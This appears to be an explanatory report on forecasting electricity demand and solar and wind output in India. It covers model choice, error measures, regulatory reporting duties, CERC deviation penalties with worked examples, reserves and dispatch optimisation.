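Sanyal and Dev (2026), in *The Duck and The Camel*, a paper from the prime minister's economic advisory council, traced demand through the record day of 21 May 2026. Demand fell overnight to 224.1 GW at 8 am, then climbed to 270.8 GW at 3:45 pm as offices opened and air conditioners came on. It dropped to 236.7 GW by 6:30 pm and rose again to about 252 GW at 10:45 pm, when people were at home. In winter, demand peaks once in the morning and again in the early evening. From January to March 2026, the day's highest peak came during solar hours on 88 of 90 days, according to CREA's *Quarterly energy snapshot for India* (2026). A forecasting model therefore has to learn a different daily curve for each season.

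Data on past load comes from the despatch centres' archives, which have to be maintained. In 2026 the eastern states were replacing their control-room software, and Bihar asked whether its old records would carry over. The supplier was still working on a tool to convert them, according to the *Agenda for 240th OCC Meeting* (2026) of the Eastern Regional Power Committee (ERPC), where the region's utilities and grid operators coordinate. West Bengal's despatch centre wanted the new system to take in weather forecasts automatically.

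*Delta-Based Target Reformulation for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) uses a typical set of data. It combines 74,460 hourly demand figures for Chandigarh, from January 2017 to June 2025, with official holidays, temperature, humidity, wind speed and wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity. The weather data came from a NASA archive of past conditions. Such records are useful for learning how load responds to heat, but a test that uses them for the hours ahead assumes a perfect weather forecast. A utility should test its model with the weather forecasts it had at the time.

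Demand also depends on the day of the week. During the hot spell of 23 to 26 April 2026, India's electricity demand reached a record 256.1 GW on Saturday, according to Renewable Watch's *India meets its all-time peak electricity demand of 256 GW* (2026). Down To Earth's *Decoding India’s record 256 GW power peak* (2026) reports that the lowest demand of those four days, around 212 GW, came at 6 pm on Sunday.

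Farm supply is unusual because the discom controls it. Many discoms supply irrigation pumps only at set hours, so the forecaster can use the timetable as an input. ERPC's *Agenda for 234th OCC Meeting* (2025) covers the eastern committee's discussion of moving this supply into solar hours without reducing the number of hours farmers get. Unless someone tells the forecaster about such a change, the model will keep predicting the load at night after it has moved to midday.

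Meters record only the electricity that the utility supplied, so an hour with heavy power cuts looks like an hour of low demand. Forecasting software trained on these records will predict low demand in similar conditions. The forecaster should add an estimate of the unmet demand to those hours or leave them out of the training data.

### Choosing and fitting a model

The simplest method needs no machine learning. An operator finds a past day that matches tomorrow's season, weekday and expected temperature, then scales up that day's load to account for growth in demand. Everyone in the control room can see how the forecast was made. The method works badly for festivals whose dates change from year to year, and fails when no past day was as hot as tomorrow is expected to be.

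Regression uses all the past days at once, by fitting a formula to them. An invented one for 4 pm might be

load = 180 GW + 4 GW × (degrees above 24°C) − 15 GW × (1 on Sundays, otherwise 0)

The formula forecasts demand of 244 GW on a 40°C weekday and 229 GW on a 40°C Sunday. An engineer can inspect each number and reject one that makes no sense. The formula also gives a forecast for 48°C, though it may be too high, because demand will rise more slowly once most air conditioners are already running at full power. But the engineer has to think of every interaction, such as heat raising demand more on working afternoons, and write it into the formula.

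Gradient-boosted trees learn these interactions from the data. A decision tree sorts past cases into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature passed 35°C or whether offices were open, and predicts the average load of the group that a new case falls into. Boosting adds hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The method runs on an ordinary computer and can work with only a few years of data. But because its predictions come from averages of past cases, it will treat a day hotter than any in its records much like the hottest day it was trained on. Engineers can reduce this problem by using a regression to model demand growth and extreme heat, then fitting the trees to the regression's errors.

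*Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) tested several methods on seven years of daily peak loads, with 365 days held back for the test. LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, was the most accurate. Its average percentage error was 42.4 per cent lower than that of a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the load from the same point in an earlier cycle. The naive forecast was off by about 6 per cent, so LightGBM's error was probably near 3.5 per cent. The gain is useful, but the naive forecast uses no weather data. Boosted trees are less accurate when one model has to cover many places. The model in *DemandCast* (2025), which covers hourly demand in 56 countries, had an average error of 9.2 per cent on data it had not been trained on.

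Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums and adjust the weights until the output fits past load. Recurrent networks carry information forward from one hour to the next, and transformers learn which earlier hours to weigh most. Neural networks can pick up patterns that nobody thought to describe, but they need more data and skill, and their errors are harder to explain. Transformers outperformed established methods in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026).

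Grid India staff have built a neural network that forecasts electricity demand for the whole country. In *ANN Based Day Ahead Forecasting Model for All India Demand*, Patel, Subhlaxmi and colleagues (2026) used demand and weather data from 2024 to forecast each five-minute block of the next day, and tested the network on January 2025. They conclude that it can support operations, but their summary gives no error figure. The January test also gives little evidence of how the network would perform during heat waves or the monsoon, when forecasts are most likely to be wrong.

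Pretrained time-series models are the newest option. Developers train them on large collections of data from many fields, and a utility can apply them to its own load without further training. They would suit a discom with a new feeder and only a few months of records. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026), models used this way had average errors from 7.7 to over 14 per cent across load, solar and wind, which the researchers judged far too high for running a grid. However, the *FETS Benchmark* (2026) concludes that pretrained models generalise well across energy data. A discom can find out whether a pretrained model is accurate enough for its own load by running it alongside its present forecast for a few months.

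For most discoms, boosted trees seem a sensible first step beyond regression because they need little computing power and no large team. A neural network is worth the extra effort if it forecasts more accurately than boosted trees on the discom's own data.

The model must be tested on data from after the period it was trained on. An engineer might fit it on 2022 to 2025 and test it on 2026. If she picked test periods at random instead, the model might be trained on the loads at 2:45 and 3:15 pm and tested on the load at 3 pm, which would make it look much better than it is. She should keep every forecast as issued, refit the model as new data arrive, and check that the new version beats the old one before switching. Sudden changes in behaviour need special handling. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026), for example, used COVID-19 indicators as well as weather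 and calendar data.

### Measuring the error

Forecasters most often report the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). For N time blocks it is

MAPE = (100 / N) × sum of |actual − forecast| / actual

If the forecast is 240 GW and actual demand is 250 GW, the error is 10/250, or 4 per cent. Operators then have to find another 10 GW at short notice, which is more than Delhi's peak demand of 8.4 GW in 2025.

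MAPE doesn't show whether a forecast is too high or too low, so a forecaster should also report bias, the average of (forecast − actual) / actual, keeping the sign. In this example the bias is −4 per cent. A forecast that is 5 per cent too high every morning and 5 per cent too low every evening can have a bias of zero and a MAPE of 5 per cent. A persistent bias is usually easier to fix than errors that cancel out, since adding a constant may be enough.

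A forecast with a low MAPE for the day can still have large errors in the evening. Suppose two forecasts cover the 96 15-minute blocks of a day, and demand is 250 GW in the eight blocks from 8 to 10 pm.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in 88 other blocks | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Error in eight evening blocks | 6 per cent | 2 per cent |
| MAPE for the day | 1.4 per cent | 2 per cent |
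| Evening shortfall if the forecast was too low | 15 GW | 5 GW |

Most operators would prefer a forecast that is more accurate after dark to one with a lower average error, because India's shortages come mainly after dark. Sanyal and Dev found that in April and May 2026, supply fell short at the non-solar peak on 36 of 61 days and at the solar peak on only six. The power exchange's day-ahead prices follow the same pattern. On 21 May, the price was ₹1.56 a unit for 1 pm and ₹10, the legal ceiling, for 6:30 pm. A useful report on a forecast's accuracy therefore gives separate errors for solar and non-solar hours and lists the largest errors.

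### Who has to forecast, and how well they do

The Grid Code requires each discom to estimate demand for the next five years. The discom must send this estimate to the state transmission utility by 31 July every year, with an hourly curve for a typical day in each month, according to *New Grid Codes*, a presentation on the national rules (Kumar, 2024). State despatch centres must send the regional centre forecasts for the next day, week, month and year. States also set their own deadlines. Madhya Pradesh's code, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, requires demand estimates for all 96 blocks of the next day by 9 am.

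Long-term forecasts are often crude. Most discoms extrapolate from past sales or estimate a single yearly peak, according to a June 2026 guideline from Prayas, described in SolarQuarter's *New Guideline Outlines Three-Stage Roadmap For Smarter Power Demand Forecasting* (2026). Prayas suggests that discoms start with company-wide daily and seasonal load curves, then forecast groups of similar feeders, and finally use data from smart meters and household surveys. It found that discoms already have much of the data they need for this.

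Short-term reporting also has gaps. After CERC's *Order in Petition No. 9/SM/2024* (2024) on preparing for seasons of fast-rising demand, Grid India reported that all the eastern states were sending day-ahead figures. By June 2026 the eastern committee was complaining that several states left out their reserves and planned purchases. It had also told the state centres to publish their forecast errors on their websites.

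Grid India publishes its forecast errors each year, including those for 2023-24 and 2024-25. These are the natural baseline for any claim that AI has improved the national forecast. Discoms tend to be vaguer about their accuracy. BSES, which serves much of Delhi, says that AI and weather forecasts help it plan with "high accuracy", but its statement in Asianet Newsable's *Delhi's peak power demand to cross 9000 MW this summer* (2026) includes no error figure.

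Grid India's national centre studied the evening ramp, when demand climbs after sunset, from November 2024 to October 2025. It found that Bihar drew 80 to 170 MW more than its schedule on average and over 750 MW more at worst. An average consistently above schedule suggests that the state's evening forecasts were too low, although plants that fail to deliver can also cause a state to draw more than scheduled.

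The CEA's year-ahead forecast of the national peak is easier to check. CEA's *Load Generation Balance Report 2026-27* puts the forecast for 2025-26 at 269.3 GW and the actual peak at 245.4 GW. It gives the error as 8.9 per cent of the forecast, which is 9.7 per cent of actual demand, the base that MAPE uses. Power Peak Digest puts the previous year's error at 2.6 per cent. The CEA report also lists past peaks, so these forecasts can be compared with the simple assumption that next year's peak will equal this year's.

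| Year | Actual peak | CEA's forecast | Last year's peak repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 249.9 GW | about 2.6 per cent too high | 2.6 per cent too low |
| 2025-26 | 245.4 GW | 9.7 per cent too high | 1.8 per cent too high |
| 2026-27, to early December | 270.8 GW | 0.3 per cent too high | 9.4 per cent too low |

The average error over the three years is 4.2 per cent for the CEA and 4.6 per cent for the simple rule, so the CEA has barely done better. Three years are too few to judge a method, and the 2026-27 figure could still change, since the previous year's peak came in January. Planners also have good reason to err on the high side, because a forecast that is too low can lead to power cuts, while one that is too high leaves discoms paying for power they don't need.

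The CEA bases this forecast on past trends and talks with utilities. It blames the 2025-26 error on the weather. In *Power Ministry teams up with IMD to develop weather tools for renewables* (Kumar, 2025), CEA chairperson Prasad also blamed the weather, citing continuous rain, and said the CEA was trying to build long-range weather tools. Machine learning cannot remove this error unless seasonal weather forecasts improve. The CEA could publish a range now, with one peak for a wet summer and another for a very hot one.

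### Heat, rooftop solar and data centres

In a heat wave, cooling demand starts around noon and lasts into the early morning, according to Business Standard's *Heatwaves, urbanisation drive record power demand, reshape energy planning*. Eastern India reached its highest demand of May 2026 at 11:23 pm on the 22nd. A model that uses only the day's maximum temperature will miss much of this night-time demand, so forecasters should add the night's minimum, the humidity and the temperatures of the previous few days, since buildings store heat.

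Discoms also need to know how strongly their customers' demand responds to the weather. In Chennai, a 1 per cent change in temperature, rainfall and other weather variables could shift a 15-minute peak by more than 2.5 per cent, according to The Federal's *How AI-ML can help India’s discoms be sustainable in scorching summer*. A strong response is plausible, but the figure is hard to use because a 1 per cent change in temperature is a different amount in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. Megawatts per degree would be clearer. If a city's demand rises by 150 MW per degree, a weather forecast that is two degrees too low leaves the discom 300 MW short, even if its software is good.

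Rooftop solar hides some electricity demand from the grid. Suppose a district uses 100 MW at noon and its panels supply 20 MW, so the discom's instruments show 80 MW. If clouds cut the panels' output to 5 MW, the load on the grid rises to 95 MW even though the district is using the same amount of electricity. On a clear day, the grid has to take over the panels' 20 MW towards sunset. Software that measures demand only by the grid's load may wrongly associate cloudy weather with higher electricity use, and the error will grow as more panels are installed.

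A better method is to add the panels' estimated output back to past grid load, forecast total consumption and rooftop output separately, and subtract the second from the first. For this, the discom needs a register of how many panels are in its area and where they are. BSES expected 250 MW from rooftops in the summer of 2026, about 4 per cent of the peak it forecast for its two Delhi companies. In its draft guidelines for longer forecasts, the CEA (2023) similarly asks utilities to project total consumption, including what rooftop panels and companies' own power plants supply, as well as demand on the grid.

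Data centres are hard to forecast mainly before they open. According to *AI Data Centre Boom to Drive 26.3 GW Power Demand, Renewables Lead* (2026), the government expects AI data centres to add 26.3 GW of load by 2031-32. That is about a tenth of India's record peak demand. Once a centre is running, its load can be predictable. *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* (2025) tested three neural networks on forecasts an hour ahead and found average errors between 2.3 and 2.6 per cent. But a new centre has no past load for a model to learn from. If it draws 500 MW from its first day, the discom's forecast will be 500 MW too low unless someone has entered the opening date and expected load by hand. Planners have a harder job, because a developer may build late, build less than expected or never build at all.

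### The 459 GW projection for 2035-36

At the October conclave, Prasad said peak demand could reach 459 GW by 2035-36, up from 250 GW in 2024-25, Financial Express reported. Forecasters can check day-ahead forecasts against actual demand 365 times a year and learn from their mistakes, but they can't check the 459 GW projection until 2036. It also depends on assumptions about incomes, industry, appliances and policy that past load data cannot confirm.

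CEA's *Guidelines for Medium and Long Term Power Demand Forecast* (2023) recommend a "partial end use" method, which adds up demand from customer groups such as homes, farms, factories and railways. Planners then check the result, preferably with an econometric model that links electricity use to measures such as income. IIT Kanpur notes in a summary of the draft that the long-term figures extend the growth rates of the medium-term forecast, so any mistake in those rates compounds.

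Peak demand would have to grow by about 5.7 per cent a year to rise from 250 GW to 459 GW in 11 years, close to the 5.6 per cent average of the nine years to 2024-25. If annual growth were one percentage point lower, the peak would be 414 GW, and if it were one point higher, 510 GW. Recent growth has varied by much more than one point. The International Energy Agency expects India's consumption to grow by 7 per cent in 2026 after 1.6 per cent in 2025, according to Financial Express' *India’s electricity demand is surging* (2026).

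The projection also seems to assume that demand will become steadier through the day and year. The projected energy total is 3,365 billion units, according to Indian Express' *AI, data centres could raise India’s peak power demand by 30GW*. Spread over a year, that is an average of 384 GW, nearly 84 per cent of the projected peak. In 2025-26 the average was 79 per cent of the peak, and at that ratio the same energy would mean a peak of around 480 GW. Data centres that run day and night would raise the ratio, while more air conditioning would probably lower it.

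Planners can correct a long-term projection if they revisit it often. In November 2024 the CEA said it would assess demand every two years instead of every five, and eventually every year, according to Power Peak Digest's *India to revamp electricity demand forecasting to enhance grid stability* (2024). If peak demand grew at a steady rate from 250 GW to 459 GW, it would reach about 279 GW in 2026-27, some 8 GW above the highest demand India had met by early December.

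## Forecasting solar and wind output

Besides forecasting tomorrow's demand, grid operators have to forecast how much of it solar and wind plants will meet, because coal, gas, hydro and storage must supply the rest. Khattar and Joshi both want AI to improve the solar and wind forecasts, but in Hindustan Times' account of their speeches, neither mentions how accurate current forecasts are.

### From weather to megawatts

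A forecast of tomorrow's output starts with a weather model. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and a supercomputer uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move between them. This gives the expected sunlight, wind and temperature in each box.

India wants weather forecasts at a resolution of 4 km by 4 km, according to Down To Earth's *India to improve weather forecasting accuracy for better power demand estimation*. Each grid square would cover 16 square kilometres, while a 100 MW solar plant takes up about two. "You need a very, very granular forecast," Prasad of the CEA told a conference, Sethuraman reported for Reuters.

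Forecasters therefore correct the weather forecast for each site. Training slides from POSOCO (2024), Grid India's former name, show finer calculations over a wind farm that account for terrain and are then combined with live turbine data. Machine learning is good at such corrections. If the weather model has overestimated the evening wind at a site by one metre per second for most of the past year, the software can learn to subtract that amount. It can also learn that the error is larger when the wind comes over a nearby ridge.

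The next step is to convert weather into power. For a solar plant, a simple formula is

output = capacity × (sunlight / 1,000) × (1 − 0.004 × (panel temperature − 25))

with sunlight in watts per square metre and temperature in °C. At 800 watts and a panel temperature of 55°C, a 100 MW plant produces about 70 MW, before losses in its wires and inverters. A forecast with 10 per cent too much sunlight will be about 10 per cent too high.

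Wind power forecasts are more sensitive than solar forecasts to errors in the weather forecast. Below a turbine's full output, power rises roughly with the cube of wind speed, so a forecast that is 10 per cent too high for wind speed is about 33 per cent too high for power. Turbines shut down in gales to prevent damage, so a small error in wind speed can also lead to a forecast of full output when there is none, or the reverse.

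Engineers can also train software to predict power directly from the weather forecast and the plant's past output. This software accounts for details that the formula leaves out, such as a hill that shades the panels in late afternoon. The forecaster adds up the predicted output of the plants to get a total for the state or region, and repeats the calculation during the day as new weather forecasts and plant readings arrive.

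### AI weather models and cloud tracking

AI weather models replace the physical equations with a rule learned from decades of past weather. The model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state a few hours later, then uses that prediction to make the next one. Training takes a lot of computing, but each forecast takes minutes, so a forecaster can run the model many times with slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results diverge. The model needs good observations of current weather, and it may do badly in conditions that were rare in its training data.

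Satellite images are more useful for forecasting the next few hours. Software compares successive images to find the clouds' speed and direction, then calculates when their shadows will reach each plant. Neural networks can also learn how clouds tend to grow or break up. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection of projects from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes one by Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit. Its cloud tracking made solar forecasts 5 per cent more accurate two hours ahead, double the gain from traditional weather services. Open Climate Fix built its early solar forecasts for Britain, so an Indian buyer should ask for the accuracy gain measured over a monsoon.

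A cloud 30 km from a solar plant and moving toward it at 40 km an hour arrives in 45 minutes. Control-room operators can use that time to get another plant ready to raise its output. The solar plant's owner can do little with the warning, because a revised schedule takes effect only from the seventh or eighth time block, roughly an hour and a half to two hours later. Developers asked for the third or fourth block, according to CERC's *Determination of value of “X” for computation of the deviation* (2026), an order on what plants pay for missing their schedules. CERC replied that a shorter notice period would affect reserves and power markets, and said it was discussing the matter with Grid India.

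### Why a region is easier to forecast than a plant

One cloud can take a 100 MW solar plant from 80 MW to 30 MW within minutes. Elsewhere in the state other plants are coming out of shadow at the same time, so the total changes much less. Forecast errors partly cancel for the same reason. Suppose 25 plants of 100 MW each have a typical error (standard deviation) of 15 MW, and their errors are unrelated. The typical error of the total is

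√25 × 15 = 75 MW

The error is five times one plant's, but the capacity is 25 times as large, so the error falls from 15 per cent of capacity to 3 per cent.

In practice the errors are related, because one weather system covers many plants. If the correlation between any two of n plants is r, the typical error of the total is

15 × √(n + n(n − 1)r)

For 25 plants whose forecast errors have a correlation of 0.3, the combined error is about 215 MW, or 8.6 per cent of capacity. Adding more plants with the same correlation could never bring it below about 8.2 per cent. Plants that are far apart reduce the error more because their weather is less similar.

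CERC lets solar and wind plants add their deviations together if they feed the same pooling station, the substation where their power enters the grid. Continuum, a developer, objected that this achieves little where neighbouring plants have the same wind or sun. But Prayas calculated that pooling could reduce deviation charges by 30 to 65 per cent, so even neighbours' errors seem to cancel enough to be useful. Few plants had chosen to pool by March 2026.

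Errors across a whole state can still be large in megawatts. Karnataka's despatch centre told CERC that in 2024-25 the state's wind output differed from schedule by more than 250 MW for over 60 per cent of the time, and its solar output did so for about 37 per cent of the time.

### Who makes the forecasts

The Renewable Energy Management Centres (REMCs) are forecasting desks that work alongside load despatch centres. The government set them up under its Green Energy Corridor scheme, and according to CERC, they have operated since 2020-21. Their software combines its own forecast with forecasts from three outside providers, weather data and live readings from plants. The combined forecasts cover individual pooling stations, states and the whole country, from 15 minutes to a week ahead.

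Combining forecasts reduces error in the same way as combining plants. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts with unrelated errors would cut the typical error by 42 per cent. The real gain is smaller because the providers probably use some of the same weather models.

Each plant that sells between states also has to submit a schedule. Its owner can use the REMC's forecast or one from a qualified coordinating agency, a company that forecasts and schedules for the plants at a pooling station and divides the deviation charges among them. Owners pay for deviations from the schedule whichever forecast they use, so an REMC loses no money when its forecast is wrong. NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory, reviewed India's arrangements and suggested incentives to improve forecasts and to use the most accurate ones.

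Andhra Pradesh's discoms told CERC that developers were not doing enough to improve their forecasts, while developers blamed errors on coarse weather data and unpredictable clouds. Some respondents wanted REMCs to publish data on the accuracy of their own forecasts. That would help settle the argument, since a developer whose forecasts for its plant were much less accurate than the REMC's could not blame the weather alone.

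### What a wrong schedule costs

The charges are in CERC's *Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (Deviation Settlement Mechanism and Related Matters) Regulations, 2024* (2024). For a solar or wind plant that sells between states, the deviation in each time block is

deviation (%) = 100 × (actual − scheduled) / (X% of available capacity + (100 − X)% of schedule)

Available capacity is the combined rating of the inverters or turbines that can run in that block. CERC has set X at 100 until 31 March 2027, so for now only available capacity counts. As one commenter pointed out, the printed formula divides megawatt-hours by megawatts, so the capacity must first be converted to megawatt-hours. Over 15 minutes, 100 MW is 25 MWh.

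These are the rates since 1 April 2026. The contract rate is the price at which the plant sells its power.

| Solar or wind-solar hybrid | Wind | Plant pays for a shortfall | Plant receives for an excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 per cent | Up to 10 per cent | Contract rate | Contract rate |
| 5 to 10 per cent | 10 to 15 per cent | 110 per cent of contract rate | 90 per cent of contract rate |
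| Beyond 10 per cent | Beyond 15 per cent | 200 per cent of contract rate | Nothing |

Suppose a 100 MW solar plant schedules 80 MW and delivers 68 MW. It is 12 MW short, or 3 MWh over the block, and its deviation is 3/25, or 12 per cent. Solar tariffs that CERC adopted in March 2026 ranged from ₹2.43 to ₹2.69 per kilowatt-hour, according to Power Peak Digest's *CERC clears over 13,000 MW in March adoption orders* (2026). At ₹2.50, or ₹2,500 per MWh, the plant pays

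- 1.25 MWh × ₹2,500 = ₹3,125 for the first 5 per cent
- 1.25 MWh × ₹2,750 = ₹3,437.50 for the next 5 per cent
- 0.5 MWh × ₹5,000 = ₹2,500 for the last 2 per cent

Of the ₹9,062.50 total, ₹7,500 is repayment for 3 MWh that the plant never delivered, since the buyer pays for the full 20 MWh on the schedule. The remaining ₹1,562.50 is the penalty, equal to 3.7 per cent of the ₹42,500 the plant would have earned by scheduling 68 MW correctly.

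The same mistake costs very different amounts under other versions of the rules.

| Rule | Cost of the 12 MW error |
|---|---|
| Solar plant before April 2026 | ₹125 |
| Solar plant now | ₹1,562.50 |
| Wind plant now, at the same price | ₹125 |
| Existing solar plant from April 2031, when X is 0 | ₹2,750 |
| Future plant, grid frequency at 50.00 Hz | Nothing |
| Future plant, grid frequency below 49.90 Hz | ₹5,000 |

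The cost rises by 2031 because CERC will gradually replace capacity with the schedule in the formula. X for solar falls to 90 in April 2027 and 0 in April 2031, while X for wind falls to 0 slightly more slowly. At 0, the 12 MW error is 15 per cent of the 80 MW schedule. Percentage errors will be even larger in the early morning, when plants schedule little power. If a plant schedules 5 MW at dawn and delivers 8 MW, its error is 3 per cent of its capacity but 60 per cent of its schedule. CERC has asked the national despatch centre for a procedure to deal with periods with such small schedules.

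The last two rows assume that the table for coal and other conventional plants, which links charges to frequency, applies unchanged to future solar and wind plants. Those plants will come under the same rules if developers bid for them from January 2027 onward or, where there is no bidding, if they start operating from January 2029 onward, according to Energetica India's *CERC Brings Future Wind-Solar Sellers Under General Seller Deviation Rules* (2026). Linking charges to frequency makes sense because a shortfall does more harm when the grid is already short of power. Ojha's *India's MNRE pushes for separate DSM rules for PV and wind projects* (2026) reports that Joshi's own ministry had urged CERC to keep separate rules for solar and wind.

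CERC delayed the change to the formula until April 2027, which some coverage described as a delay to the stricter rules. The narrower bands took effect in April 2026, as The Indian Express' *Relief to wind, solar generators* explains. The Karnataka High Court stayed the rules from 27 April to 10 June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *New grid penalty rules could dent renewable earnings, trigger tariff concerns*. CERC's March order also bars coercive action while the Delhi High Court's interim protection lasts. In October, the ratings agency Crisil was treating the rules as in effect, but plant owners may still need to check whether a court order covers them.

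Estimates of the total cost vary widely. Keshari's *Tighter DSM rules for grid stability raise concerns over RE viability* (2026) reports that Grid India simulated 16 plants and found possible revenue losses of 3.5 to 11.1 per cent for solar and up to 48 per cent for wind. Crisil expects the charges to cut a project's rate of return by 0.5 to 1 percentage point if its owner does nothing about them, according to Business Standard's *Stricter DSM rules may cut renewable project IRRs* (2026). The solar industry's submission to CERC equates an 11 per cent loss of revenue with about 5.5 points of return. At that ratio, Crisil's figure equals a loss of 1 to 2 per cent of revenue. REConnect Energy, a forecasting company, told Keshari that plants selling between states would spend 0.3 to 4 per cent of revenue.

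Crisil's estimate seems the better guide to the next few years, because Grid India deliberately included some plants with poor forecasts in its sample and the simulation assumed that owners would not change how they schedule. The 48 per cent figure still shows how exposed a badly forecast wind plant could become as X falls.

### Results from Indian projects

Open Climate Fix has the best-known AI forecasting projects in India. It forecasts wind output in Rajasthan for RUVNL, the state's power-purchasing company, a day ahead and during the day, according to its *Wind Forecasting*. Its solar model combines live readings from panels with weather forecasts and satellite images. Its *Accurate forecasting tools are essential to support India’s renewables boom* credits the solar model with lowering costs and emissions in Rajasthan, but gives no amount or baseline.

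The only specific figure comes from Open Climate Fix (2026), a non-profit, which reports that the wind forecast reduced penalties at Adani Green, a large developer, by an average of 13 per cent. It gave the figure when announcing a partnership with Google DeepMind to bring DeepMind's AI weather models into Indian grid operations. Adani Green was already using the forecast by then, so the figure is not evidence of what the partnership will achieve.

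It also does not mean that the forecasts became 13 per cent more accurate. If the solar plant in the example had been 11 MW short instead of 12, its error would have been 8 per cent smaller, but its penalty would have fallen by 40 per cent, from ₹1,562.50 to ₹937.50, because the whole reduction would have been in the most expensive band. A buyer should ask for the error in megawatts before and after, over the same season and against the forecast the plant used previously. Business Standard's *Smart tech powers India's energy needs* (2026) reports that Serentica, another developer, says it uses machine learning to forecast generation, but the article gives no results.

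Data from Tamil Nadu could show whether tougher rules improve forecasts. The state's regulator has measured deviations against the schedule since April 2024, as CERC plans to do from 2031. Comparing forecast errors in the state before and after April 2024, with a neighbouring state as a control, would give CERC better evidence than a simulation.

### Ranges and reserves

A probabilistic forecast gives a range, for example an 80 per cent chance that output will be between 4,600 and 5,300 MW. This shows how wrong the forecast might be, which a single number such as 5,000 MW does not. Forecasters can produce the range by running a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and converting each result into an estimate of power output.

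Engineers can also train software to predict the ends of the range directly. If they penalise overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates, the software will predict a level that output should exceed nine times out of ten. They can then check the prediction by counting how often output fell below that level. If it did so on three days in ten, the range is too narrow, and operators who rely on it will hold too little reserve.

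The wider the forecast range, the more reserve a control room needs. If errors follow a normal distribution, a reserve of 2.33 times the typical error is enough 99 per cent of the time. For a state that expects 5,000 MW from solar and wind, the reserve might look like this.

| Weather | Typical error | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear winter day | 150 MW | 350 MW |
| Ordinary day | 300 MW | 700 MW |
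| Broken monsoon cloud | 600 MW | 1,400 MW |

An operator who held 700 MW of reserve every day would pay for twice what was needed in clear weather and run short about one time in eight under broken cloud. Large forecast errors are often more common than a normal distribution predicts, so setting the reserve from past forecast errors in similar weather is safer.

The reserve also has to cover errors in the demand forecast. If the typical error is 300 MW for solar and wind and 400 MW for demand, and the errors are unrelated, the combined error is √(300² + 400²), or 500 MW. The reserve is then about 1,165 MW. Calculating a separate reserve for each and adding them would give 1,630 MW, which is more than needed. WRI's *Big Data Improves Renewable Power Forecasts. Will It Help India?* puts the benefit of a 10 per cent improvement in wind forecasts at tens of millions of dollars a year for the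 western US grid, because operators could keep less back-up generation running.

Operators also need room to reduce output. On Sunday 25 May 2025, demand was low, the weather was bad and few plants could cut their generation further. According to CERC, India's grid frequency was above 50.05 Hz for about 30 per cent of the day, including around two continuous hours during daylight. A forecast that gave the chance of unusually low demand coinciding with high solar output would have been useful that weekend.

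### How these forecasts fail

Dust in the air dims the sunlight reaching solar panels, and dust on the panels lowers their output until rain or washing removes it. If panels lose 0.5 per cent of their output a day, a forecast that assumes clean panels will be about 10 per cent too high after three weeks. Software that has adjusted to dirty panels will forecast too little output after a wash, so it needs the cleaning dates as an input. NVIDIA's *Sun in Their AIs* suggests that Open Climate Fix's models could be adapted to detect when a sandstorm will cover panels, which would be valuable in Rajasthan if it worked.

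Monsoon clouds are hard to forecast because they can form over a plant within an hour. Satellite tracking projects the movement of existing clouds, so it gives little warning of new ones. Forecast errors also tend to be shared across a region, and pooling plants helps least when their errors are shared. A year of data gives the software only one monsoon to learn from.

A forecast for the next few hours depends on live readings from the plant. If a communications link fails and the system records zero at noon, software may treat the zero as a very dark cloud and lower its forecast for the afternoon. A frozen reading is harder to notice because it looks plausible. The program should reject readings that do not change or that contradict the satellite image, and use the weather forecast until the link works again.

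Curtailment can corrupt the training data. Suppose a plant could produce 90 MW on a clear day, but the control room orders it to stay at 50 MW because the lines are full. Unless someone has recorded the order, the software learns that clear skies at noon produce 50 MW. It may score well in tests if the same orders recur, then forecast 40 MW too little on the first clear day without one. As with power cuts in demand records, forecasters can leave those blocks out or estimate what the plant could have produced.

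The schedules that plants submit may also differ from what their owners expect. Suppose a plant's output is equally likely to be 60 or 80 MW. Under the formula due in 2031, scheduling 72 MW instead of 70 MW would reduce the owner's average penalties by about 6 per cent, because the same error in megawatts is a smaller percentage of a higher schedule. The gain is small for one plant, but if many owners did the same, control room operators would expect more power than the plants would deliver on average.

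Andhra Pradesh's despatch centre has accused wind companies of "persistent over-scheduling", according to the Delhi High Court's *Indian Wind Power Association & Ors vs Union Of India* (2026). In April 2026 the centre cited this, along with unpaid deviation charges, when it gave two companies permission to sell power for only a week at a time. The companies went to court, arguing that this breached the interim orders protecting them. Regular over-scheduling can be deliberate or result from a biased forecast, and the schedules alone don't show which. If the REMC's forecast for the same plant was consistently lower and closer to the actual output, the owner would need to explain why it scheduled more.

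## Scheduling plants, storage and power lines

Control rooms use forecasts of demand, solar and wind to decide which plants to run and how much each should produce. Joshi wants AI to improve these decisions to reduce curtailment, according to Hindustan Times. Grid India already makes many of these decisions with optimisation software that does not learn from past data, which is the baseline for judging any new AI tool.

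### From forecast to instructions

Coal units need hours to start, so operators choose a day ahead which ones to have running, a process called unit commitment. The choice is awkward because India's coal plants have to run at 55 per cent of capacity or more, according to Business Today's *Grid bottleneck* (2026). If operators want a 500 MW unit at full output at 8 pm, they usually have to take at least 275 MW from it at noon, even if solar plants could supply that power.

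Economic dispatch then sets the output of each running plant in each time block. The software looks for the cheapest combination of outputs that meets demand, keeps every plant between its minimum and maximum, and overloads no line:

minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ subject to Σ pᵢ = D, mᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ Mᵢ and |Fₗ(p)| ≤ Lₗ

Here pᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ its energy charge, and mᵢ and Mᵢ its minimum and maximum output. D is demand, Fₗ(p) is the flow that those outputs cause on line l, and Lₗ is the line's limit. Fuller versions add start-up costs, reserves, storage and limits on how fast each plant can change its output.

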